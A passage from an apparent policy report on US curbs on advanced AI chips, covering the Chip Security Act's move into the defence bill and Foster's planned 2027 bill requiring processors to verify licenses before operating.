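| Commerce Department's remote-access rule | Chinese companies' use of chips abroad | No | Issued |
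| Foster's licensing proposal | Permission for advanced chips to operate | Yes | Planned for 2027 |

Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed on 3 December to let the Chip Security Act be included in the defence bill. Congress still had to pass that bill, as it has every year for half a century. CSIS analysed a draft of the Act and noted that it postponed more invasive measures, such as slowing chips down, until after a feasibility study.

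Foster's next proposal would go much further. He told MIT Technology Review that he would introduce a bill in 2027 requiring licenses for advanced processors, and that each processor would have to verify its license before connecting. Tech.co's *New Bipartisan Bill Takes Aim at Nvidia Chip Smuggling* reported a similar plan of his in 2025, under which chips without a proper license would not start. If the US government issued the licenses and NVIDIA kept signing the firmware, the result would be arrangement B with a single country as the authority. A foreign buyer would then depend on an American company for firmware and on the American government for permission to run the chip.
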